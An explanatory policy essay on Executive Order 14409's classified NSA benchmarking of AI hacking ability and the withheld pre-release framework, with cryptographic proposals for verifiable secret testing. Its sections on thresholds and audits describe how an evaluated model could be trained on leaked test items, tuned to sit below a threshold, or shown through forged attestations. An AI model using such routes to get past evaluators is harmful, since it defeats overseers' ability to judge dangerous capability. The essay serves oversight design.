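Governments that test AI models for hacking ability keep secrets too. In the United States, an intelligence agency decides which models count as dangerous, and the public can't see its tests or its threshold. Officials have also withheld their rules for reviewing the models.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and section 3 deals with testing:

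- *3(a), the test.* The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the hacking ability of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
- *3(b), the framework.* The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners.
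- *3(c), the disclaimer.* Nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If the developer of Kestrel, the imagined closed model, plans to give it to a group of banks and hospitals on March 31, the government could have it from March 1. The banks and hospitals might then use it for weeks before the public gets it, and the order sets no limit on that second period.

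Only part of this is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, points out that a developer can decline to hand over its model but can't decline the label, because the NSA applies it "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

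The disclaimer also limits only section 3, so officials can still restrict a model under another law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Clause 5(c) prevents anyone from using the order itself to sue the government. If officials kept Kestrel for 60 days or leaked it, the developer would have to find a different law to sue under.

OpenAI's next release shows how the arrangement worked before the framework was ready. On June 26 the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. The general release followed on July 9, a day after news that the administration had approved it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. Foundation for American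 Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a group closer to the political right, had reached much the same conclusion by June 26.

OpenAI consented just after the government had shut down a competitor's best models, so its consent is weak evidence that the programme is voluntary. Nobody has shown what would have happened if it had refused. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants Congress to grant that power, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

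### A framework for invited companies

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete. The official wouldn't describe its contents, and said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling". According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would learn the details. A start-up that wasn't invited therefore couldn't prepare for rules its larger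 competitors had helped write.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release.

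### Four kinds of secret

People who defend or attack "secret testing" may mean quite different things by it. The entries for Kestrel are invented.

| Secret | Example for Kestrel | Position under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | A simulated power company's network that Kestrel must take over | Classified |
| Threshold | At least 3 successes in 10 attempts | Classified |
| Result | Kestrel succeeded 4 times, so it is covered | Shared "as appropriate" |
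| Rules | The developer may ask for one retest within a week | Not designated as classified, but withheld |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test items. A developer that had the simulated network could train Kestrel on it, and the score would then show only that Kestrel remembered the answers. The items may also contain unpatched flaws or resemble real American systems. But secrecy can also hide a badly built test, so somebody outside the NSA should check the items. The agency could also publish items once it stops using them.

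Whether to publish thresholds is harder to decide, because companies do design products to stay just below published limits. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of fast AI chips to China. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip that the rule didn't cover because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Officials closed that loophole a year later. An AI developer could likewise reduce the one skill that the NSA measures and leave the model dangerous in other ways. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still dangerous in other ways after Moonshot weakened its ability to write exploits. A foreign government might also learn from a precise threshold what American defences can't withstand.

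Officials could still describe the threshold in words, such as "takes over a well-defended company network without human help", and keep the test network and the required score secret. A developer would then know roughly when to contact the government but could do little to cheat on the test. Several AI developers have published thresholds of this kind for their own models.

One reason to keep test results secret is that they can show spies which models are worth stealing. If the NSA announced that an unreleased model had broken into every network it was tested on, spies would know which company to target. Most of this concern disappears when the model is released, because customers can then try it and the developer often publishes its own scores. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 gave success counts for that model and for leading American ones without explaining how to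 repeat the attacks.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Such a pause deprives defenders of useful warnings. A bank that learns a new model can take over networks like its own, for example, has a reason to patch faster. The words "as appropriate" also allow officials to keep a result from the model's developer, even though the developer needs it to improve the safeguards.

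### Whether these reasons apply to the rules

None of these reasons for secrecy applies to the rules of the testing process. Knowing the deadlines wouldn't help a developer train a model to pass, and a spy would gain little from learning how to request a retest. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) quotes him and mentions two defences of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the document was still changing.

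National security may justify withholding a few passages. The order requires that models be protected from theft and disloyal insiders while the government has them, and a description of where officials store a model would help a thief. Officials could black out those passages and publish the rest.

One reason to publish a document while it is still changing is that outsiders can point out mistakes before it is final. Officials published a draft of the 2015 export rules on intrusion software, so security researchers could object in time. If the AI framework contains a similar mistake, only the invited companies can point it out, and they may benefit from the mistake.

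Developers also need to know the testing rules because test results vary by chance. Under the invented threshold of 3 successes in 10 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would reach the threshold about 32 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 40 per cent would miss it about 17 per cent of the time. A fair process has to set how many attempts the NSA makes and whether either side can ask for more, and developers have to know those rules to tell whether the agency followed them.

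The names of the trusted partners and the criteria for choosing them need to be treated separately. A list of everyone with early access to a model would help an attacker who wanted to steal that access, although Anthropic itself named many of its first Glasswing partners. The criteria wouldn't help an attacker in this way, and without them a hospital that officials turn away can't find out what it would have to change.

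There is also a risk of favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other. It has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could neither detect nor rule out such a choice while both the list and the criteria are secret.

### The freedom-of-information case

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which may withhold them only under listed exemptions. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 and sued them on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants, and the criteria for granting access, but expressly leaves out the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

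The complaint argues that secret rules disable the usual checks, because Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen and courts can't review decisions they can't identify. It contrasts the government's secrecy with the companies' disclosures. On August 26, about six weeks after the Hugging Face breach became public, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on it. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions. The comparison is fair but limited, because OpenAI was explaining a breach that its victim had already made public, and it had a reputation to repair.

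In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages of documents. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows that many of the pages were filled with grey boxes. The documents revealed little except that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Its letter of October 30 came with a *Vaughn index*, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which covers 60 pages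 in all:

- A seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24. The government offers this as its record of the legal authority for the framework.
- Twenty-eight records, 46 pages in all, that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have a model before its release. All but one are emails.

The government relies on several exemptions of differing strength. One protects national security information, but only if officials have properly classified it. In August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or it may contain classified passages. A judge could ask which is the case, although American judges usually defer to officials on what would damage national security.

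Another exemption, which protects internal deliberation and advice to the president, fits the May draft much better than a finished document that officials apply and have shown to companies. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that agencies can't use the exemption for deliberation to hide the rules they actually follow. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the Obama administration to release an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that it had circulated widely inside the government. These precedents support Protect Democracy's case on this exemption, but they wouldn't defeat a valid classification. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the grounds by early November.

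In the index, the government justifies withholding partners' names partly because they come from confidential customer lists submitted by the companies. If developers nominate partners mainly from their customers, organisations that buy little AI may never be considered. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as candidates for access to covered models, but few of them are likely to be important customers of a frontier developer. Protect Democracy makes a similar point about people who write open-source software, who seem to have no way to apply.

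FOIA is a weak tool for this kind of oversight even when agencies reply on time. Protect Democracy got its index within twelve weeks, but in that time companies released several new models under rules the public still hadn't seen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year.

### One body sets the standard and applies it

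The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The agency might use a faulty test or treat two similar models differently, and a developer that suspected an error couldn't prove it.

The Federation proposes two changes. First, the Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from among the *federally funded research and development centres*, nonprofit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Second, NIST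 would publish "function-based" criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. For example, any organisation that runs a water supply or maintains software used in millions of devices might qualify, provided it can keep the model secure.

The second change would require little and would let a rejected applicant understand the decision. The first would help more with technical errors than with political pressure. The centres are independent of the developers, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work, so an assessor that contradicted the NSA's director would be contradicting an important client. The Federation also concedes that an extra step takes time, which is scarce if the government has a model for at most 30 days.

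### Congress and the Super Intelligence Force

Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. Several senators also wrote to ask for information.

Some members of Congress want to require testing by law. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review and penalize companies that don't comply (Faegre Drinker, 2026). This would answer the complaint that the voluntary system is effectively licensing, because the requirement would be explicit. It would also strengthen the case for publishing the rules, because American courts expect the government to give fair notice before it punishes anyone.

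On September 29, the White House announced a further executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. A few days later, the White House added another body, a task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

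Stan reports that the force began work with a 120-day deadline, which would fall in early 2027. The force's demand for prompt incident reports is hard to reconcile with government officials' refusal to publish seven pages of procedure. The force could change this without new legislation, because the order doesn't require anyone to keep the framework secret.

### Other institutions with public rules and secret content

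The US government already runs programmes that keep sensitive facts secret but publish the rules. The closest parallel is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which has a public charter and also includes the NSA. Three other institutions have done this for longer.

The Federation takes the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) as a model for its assessors. Since 2011 the programme has approved cloud services for federal agencies. The security requirements are public, an accredited outside firm tests each service against them, and officials decide whether to approve it. The detailed findings stay confidential, but anyone can look up which services are approved.

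FedRAMP has worked moderately well. Agencies can reuse each other's approvals, and companies know what they have to do. But in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 15 of 24 agencies didn't always use it. In 2024 the same office reported that an approval could cost from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Companies also pay their own assessors. Approval doesn't guarantee security either. In 2023 hackers linked to China stole senior officials' email from an approved Microsoft service. They used an old signing key that Microsoft should have retired, so the published requirements don't seem to have helped the hackers.

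An *inspector general* is an official inside an agency who audits it and reports to its head and Congress. Inspectors general can read classified files and often publish their reports with the secrets removed. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The NSA's inspector general could check whether the director applied the same threshold to every company.

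Such an audit wouldn't need a new institution, but it would depend on the inspector's independence. Inspectors general can recommend changes but can't order them, and presidents can remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. That September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate the inspectors.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, created in 1978, approves wiretaps of suspected spies and terrorists. Its judges sit in secret and usually hear only the government's side, although the law they apply is public. In its first three decades the court approved more than 99 per cent of applications. That figure makes the court look more compliant than it was, since judges often required changes first, and in 2009 one found that the NSA had repeatedly broken the court's rules on phone records. But the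 court approved all four applications to wiretap Carter Page without discovering the errors in them. A judge who hears only one side has little chance of noticing what it leaves out. The NSA's director could face the same problem if a developer tested its own model and reported only the tests the model passed.

The court's worst failure involved a classified interpretation of a public law, which let the government collect business records that were "relevant" to an investigation. From 2006 the court accepted that these could include the phone records of nearly all Americans. The public learned of this interpretation from a leak in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court, hearing both sides in public, held that the law didn't allow this collection, and Congress ended it.

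Congress also required the government to publish the court's important interpretations of the law, at least in summary, and required the court to appoint outside lawyers to argue in cases that raise new legal questions. The names of the people under surveillance remain secret. Similar reforms could apply to Executive Order 14409. Like the phone-records law, the order is public, but the seven pages that determine how officials apply it are not. Officials could publish those pages without the sensitive passages and let a lawyer with a security clearance argue for a developer or an excluded partner challenging a decision.

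## Proving a claim without revealing the secret

Some things are worth keeping secret, such as test items, unpatched flaws and model weights. Outsiders still want evidence about them, and there are several ways to provide some of it without revealing the secret.

### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope on public display. To commit to a text *m*, its author chooses a long random number *r*, joins the two and publishes their hash:

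*c* = H(*r* || *m*)

H is a hash function such as SHA-3, and || means "followed by". To open the commitment later, the author publishes *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*. A good commitment is *hiding*, meaning nobody can work out *m* from *c*, and *binding*, meaning the author can't find a different text that fits the same *c*.

The random number *r* keeps the message *m* hidden. Suppose a program has 50,000 files and the developer commits only to the name of the one that contains a flaw. Without *r*, an attacker could hash all 50,000 names in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. If *r* is 256 bits long, the attacker would also have to guess *r*, which is infeasible. The length of *r* has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, the developer could later move the boundary between *r* and *m*, since "12" followed by "34 flaws" gives the same string as "123" followed by "4 flaws".

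Suppose Kestrel, the imagined closed model, finds a flaw in a video decoder:

1. On March 1 its developer writes a report with steps for reproducing the flaw, chooses *r* and publishes *c*.
2. On March 2 it sends the report and *r* to the decoder's maintainer, who reproduces the flaw and checks that the report matches *c*.
3. On April 15 the maintainer releases a patch.
4. On May 15 the developer publishes the report and *r*. Anyone can recompute *c*, then try the steps on the old version of the decoder.

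The matching hash proves only that the developer had this text by March 1, since a false report would have matched too. Carlini and colleagues concede that the files behind the hashes they published with Mythos Preview in April 2026 "could be empty". Those hashes represented exploits and flaws that included attacks on web browsers, a smartphone lock screen bypass and weaknesses in cryptography libraries.

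Carlini and colleagues describe hashing each document but don't mention including a random number. This matters little for a long report, because an attacker would have to guess it word for word. They also attribute binding to the difficulty of recovering a text from its hash, but binding requires a stronger property, that nobody can find two texts with the same hash, because a dishonest author can choose both. The hash function they used, SHA-3-224, should have this property too, since finding such a pair would take about 2^112 attempts.

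### Counting the envelopes that stay closed

A developer can mislead the public even if every hash is valid. The developer could commit to 1,000 unchecked reports, wait for maintainers to confirm 100 of them, and reveal only those. Readers would see 100 correct claims, all made in advance, and would never learn about the other 900. The developer therefore has to publish the total number of commitments and account for the failures.

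Anthropic now does much of this in a public ledger. On November 2, 2026, the ledger listed 7,349 hashes, about one for every five of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had reported (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic promises never to remove a hash and to mark withdrawn entries (*About this dashboard*, 2026). But if it withdraws an entry before revealing its contents, outsiders see only the hash and a date, so they can count the failures but not examine them.

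The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash was computed, so it does not by itself prove when the commitment was made. To prove a date, a reader needs an independent copy of the page from that time.

The published totals can also be used to check Anthropic's April estimate of more than a thousand further critical flaws, which relied on 198 reviewed reports. By November the sample had grown to 1,868, and reviewers still agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 88 per cent of cases. But most of those flaws were rated *high*, where agreement was very good. Of the 302 that Claude rated *critical*, reviewers agreed on only 170. They found 189 critical flaws in the whole sample, compared with Claude's 302, and reducing an estimate of 1,000 by the same proportion gives about 630. Anthropic explains that reviewers know each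 project's own severity rules, which Claude doesn't.

Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94 per cent as real, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers may choose not to fix. But Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 of its 5,087 reported findings without that review. Maintainers had patched 629.

The mathematics of a commitment doesn't force its author to open it on time. About three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that were still closed after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. He works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but anyone could have made the same count, which is a good argument for having a ledger. By November, Anthropic had opened dozens of entries.

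### The idea of a zero-knowledge proof

Readers can't check a commitment until they have the secret, but a *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone convince them immediately that a claim is true while revealing almost nothing else.

Suppose Ben is colour-blind and holds two balls that look identical to him. Anna wants to convince him that one is red and the other green without telling him which is which. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and brings them out again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. Ben is convinced, but he still can't tell which ball is red.

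For software, the secret is an input that makes a program do something it shouldn't. The researcher runs the program on that input and turns the run into a very long list of small calculations, each of which must follow from earlier ones. She commits to the list, and the checker's random challenges make a false step almost impossible to hide. The checker learns, for example, that some input makes the program write outside its own memory, but not what the input is.

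In an *interactive* proof, the checker sends the challenges live, so the proof convinces only that checker. In a *non-interactive* proof, the researcher derives the challenges from a hash of her own commitments, so she can post the proof for anyone to check.

### Proofs that an exploit exists

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded much of this work through its SIEVE programme. In *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020), the security company Trail of Bits aimed to prove statements about programs on x86 processors, the type in most PCs, within four years. It began with the MSP430, a much simpler chip for small devices. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes how the company's team proved that it could open a smart lock without revealing how. The statements ranged from 86 megabytes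 to 1.1 gigabytes, and a desktop PC took 23 to 256 seconds to verify them.

A second team, led by the research company Galois, worked from source code. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) proved that three real programs contained flaws: GRIT, which converts pictures for an old games console; FFmpeg, which handles video; and OpenSSL, whose Heartbleed flaw had let strangers read passwords and keys from servers' memory. The last column comes from Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs*, which gives no hardware details, so better machines may explain part of the improvement.

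| Program | Instructions in the program | Steps in the run | Time, 2023 paper | Data exchanged | Time, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB | 1 min 33 s |
| FFmpeg | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB | 10 min 29 s |
| OpenSSL | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB | 7 h 45 min |

These times are short enough to be practical for a serious flaw in an important program. But every flaw in the table was already public, and the proofs were interactive. The researchers had to split FFmpeg into parts by hand and mark which of OpenSSL's data was secret, without giving away where the flaw was. The proofs also reveal a little information, including an upper limit on how many steps the exploit takes.

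*Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) describes non-interactive proofs about compiled MSP430 programs, so a researcher doesn't need the source code. The software handled 216 instructions per second and produced 119 kilobytes of proof per instruction. A laptop can run a billion instructions in under a second, but a proof about them would take 54 days at that rate and fill 119 terabytes. The method also can't handle attacks that exploit the physical behaviour of memory chips.

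Green and colleagues warn that a researcher who chooses the wrong statement to prove can produce a valid but meaningless proof. For example, she might prove that an input crashes a video decoder but leave out the part of the program that normally rejects such inputs. Someone who understands the software still has to read the statement and decide whether it describes a real danger.

Green and colleagues suggest that a software maker could check a researcher's proof, agree on a reward and place the money with a third party until the researcher delivers the exploit. Criminals who sell exploits face the same trust problem and could use the same solution. Green and colleagues accept this, but argue that the technique doesn't help anyone find or use a flaw. That is true of the proof itself, but a more reliable market might encourage more people to sell exploits.

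Programs that run on blockchains may be the easiest place to start, because they are small and every computer on the network has to run them identically. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how a researcher could prove that a secret series of transactions would empty an account, while making public only the state of the system before and after.

### Google's proof of a quantum attack

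In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a new attack that would let a future quantum computer break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a machine with fewer than 500,000 *qubits*, the basic units of a quantum computer, could do this in about nine minutes. No such machine exists yet, but earlier estimates of the number of qubits needed were nearly 20 times as high.

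They published the estimate but not the *circuit*, the list of operations the quantum computer would carry out. Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in a separate post, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that unsupported claims about breaking a currency can damage confidence in it, so they wanted outsiders to be able to check theirs. They consulted the US government and urged other research teams to do the same.

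The proof covers one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. Google wrote a checking program that takes the secret circuit, tests it on 9,024 inputs and counts its resources. Proof software called SP1 then produced evidence that the program had run correctly and that the circuit had passed. A hash of the circuit determined the test inputs, so Google couldn't pick easy ones. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 2^130. This level of assurance is enough because the attack can tolerate a few errors.

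Readers can work out for themselves how many gates the whole attack needs. Much of the running time comes from *Toffoli gates*, which are resource-intensive operations for a quantum computer. One version of the addition circuit uses at most 2.7 million of them and 1,175 error-corrected qubits. The attack needs 28 such additions, each with about 197,000 extra gates for looking up values. The total is about 81 million gates, below the published limit of 90 million. The proof doesn't cover the figures of 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes, which depend on assumptions about future hardware.

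Symbolic Software (2026) called this a reasonable use of the technique for a disclosure problem with "no good precedent". About two weeks after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The circuit was fake, but the forged proof passed Google's verification because the checking program had mistakes that let it miscount the gates and accept operations that no quantum computer could perform.

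Google fixed the checking program and issued new proofs, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected. But until the fix, readers could not tell from a valid proof whether its author had a real attack or had only found the bugs. Google deserves credit for publishing the program, since Trail of Bits could not have found the mistakes without it.

Other failures suggest this wasn't an isolated case. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026) describes a flaw in some versions of SP1 itself that let a dishonest user build a proof the software should have rejected. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 new flaws in software of this kind, all since patched. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) explains how a compiler mistake can produce a valid proof of a wrong answer, and mentions a payment system that lost about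 $1.9 million in September 2026 because of a bug in its proof software. A regulator who accepts such proofs should require the developer to publish the checking program and pay outsiders to attack it.

### Whether the December findings could be proved this way

The companies that found cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 could offer outsiders some proof, but the best method depends on how practical their attack is.

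If the companies can already break a real key, they don't need a zero-knowledge proof to show it. Outsiders could generate a public key without anyone learning the matching private key, and the companies could then publish that private key. This would prove they can break the key but reveal nothing about how they do it.

An attack that is still too slow to run would be harder to prove. The companies could show in zero knowledge that their method breaks much smaller keys within a certain number of steps, but readers would have to trust the argument that it scales up. The companies could also formally prove how many steps the attack would take. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built a tool that lets someone show they have a valid proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, without revealing the proof. The tool could handle about 14 per cent of the theorems in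 Lean's main mathematical library within four and a half minutes each. Many attacks on cryptography also rely on assumptions that work in practice but that nobody has proved.

Both approaches normally reveal which algorithm is weak, and the companies want to hide that. The companies could instead prove that they can break at least one algorithm on a list without identifying which one, though a short list would reveal most of the secret.

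The final stage of Google's proof relies on elliptic curves, and Babbush and colleagues point out that a large quantum computer could forge it. If the December weakness affects the same kind of curve, a company that had found it might also be able to forge proofs. To avoid this, the companies would need a proof system based on hashes, which is available but usually produces larger proofs.

### Testing private weights with private questions

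An auditor may want to test Kestrel with questions its developer hasn't seen, while the developer wants to keep the weights from the auditor. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that a particular set of weights produced each answer without revealing them. But in 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and a hacking test takes thousands of passes.

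*Confidential computing* is much faster. A special processor encrypts part of its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor also contains a signing key from its manufacturer, which it uses to produce an *attestation*, here a signed statement of exactly which software it has loaded. An audit could work like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that runs the test and releases only the score. Both read its code.
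2. The processor loads the program and signs its hash.
3. Each side checks the signature and the hash. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the weights and the questions.

The restriction that protects the weights also makes the result harder to interpret. If Kestrel fails every hacking task, the auditor can't check the transcripts for a broken tool in the harness unless the program releases them too. Transcripts might reveal the developer's secrets, so the developer and auditor have to negotiate what the program releases.

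OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and public questions instead of real secrets, so it tested the procedure but not whether either side would risk anything valuable. Apple already uses related technology for some of its AI services. An iPhone sends requests to those services only through servers that can prove they run software listed in a public log.

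The added computing time is small. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7 per cent, and large models by almost nothing. Agreeing on the program and checking its code would probably be a much greater burden.

Security is the main worry. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD systems, which let them forge attestations. They could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. The manufacturers consider physical attacks out of scope for these products.

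That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud company, but not for an audit in the developer's own data centre. A dishonest developer would have the physical access needed to read the private questions and train its next model on them, or to forge an attestation for a weaker model. An auditor who hosts the machine could try to steal the weights in the same way. A neutral site with cameras, where both sides put seals on the machine, would be safer. For a valuable model, confidential computing should therefore be used in addition to ordinary physical security.

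### Escrow, cleared reviewers and redacted reports

*Code escrow* is an older method that needs no special mathematics. A company deposits its source code with a neutral third party, which releases it under agreed conditions, such as the company's bankruptcy or a court order. A regulator could require the maker of a hacking harness to deposit every version, so that investigators could examine the one used in an attack.

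Companies don't always accept escrow. In 2005 North Carolina required makers of voting machines to put their source code in escrow. Diebold objected that its machines contained software from other companies that it couldn't hand over. It failed to get an exemption in court and left the state's market. A deposit may be useless if nobody checks it, so the escrow agent should build the program from the deposited code and compare it with the one on sale.

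Escrow is riskier for model weights, because anyone who steals them can use them immediately. The developer could deposit an encrypted copy and divide the key among three organisations so that any two could unlock it together. A single dishonest employee or a single break-in would then not be enough to expose the weights.

*Cleared reviewers* are outside experts who are allowed to see the secret but promise to protect it. They can judge whether a claim matters, which no cryptographic proof can do. A reviewer could have told Google's readers whether the secret circuit was a real advance, even while the checking program had bugs. But the public has to trust the reviewers, and a government that grants the clearances can exclude its critics. The reviewers should at least be free to publish their names and whether they agree with the official conclusion.

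California used such reviewers in 2007, when it commissioned university researchers to examine the source code of its voting machines. They published reports on serious flaws in all three systems they studied, but put the details that would have helped an attacker in confidential annexes for the state. The secretary of state, who had the full text, then withdrew approval of the machines and allowed them back only under new conditions.

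Developers could use commitments to make redacted reports more trustworthy. A developer would publish a separate commitment for each passage it blacks out and give the regulator the full text with the random numbers. The regulator could then confirm that its text is the one the developer committed to, and a court could later order the release of one passage without the others. The random numbers are needed to stop readers from guessing the missing text. If the missing passage is a success rate in whole per cent, it has only 101 possible values, and without *r* any reader could find the right one instantly by trying them all.
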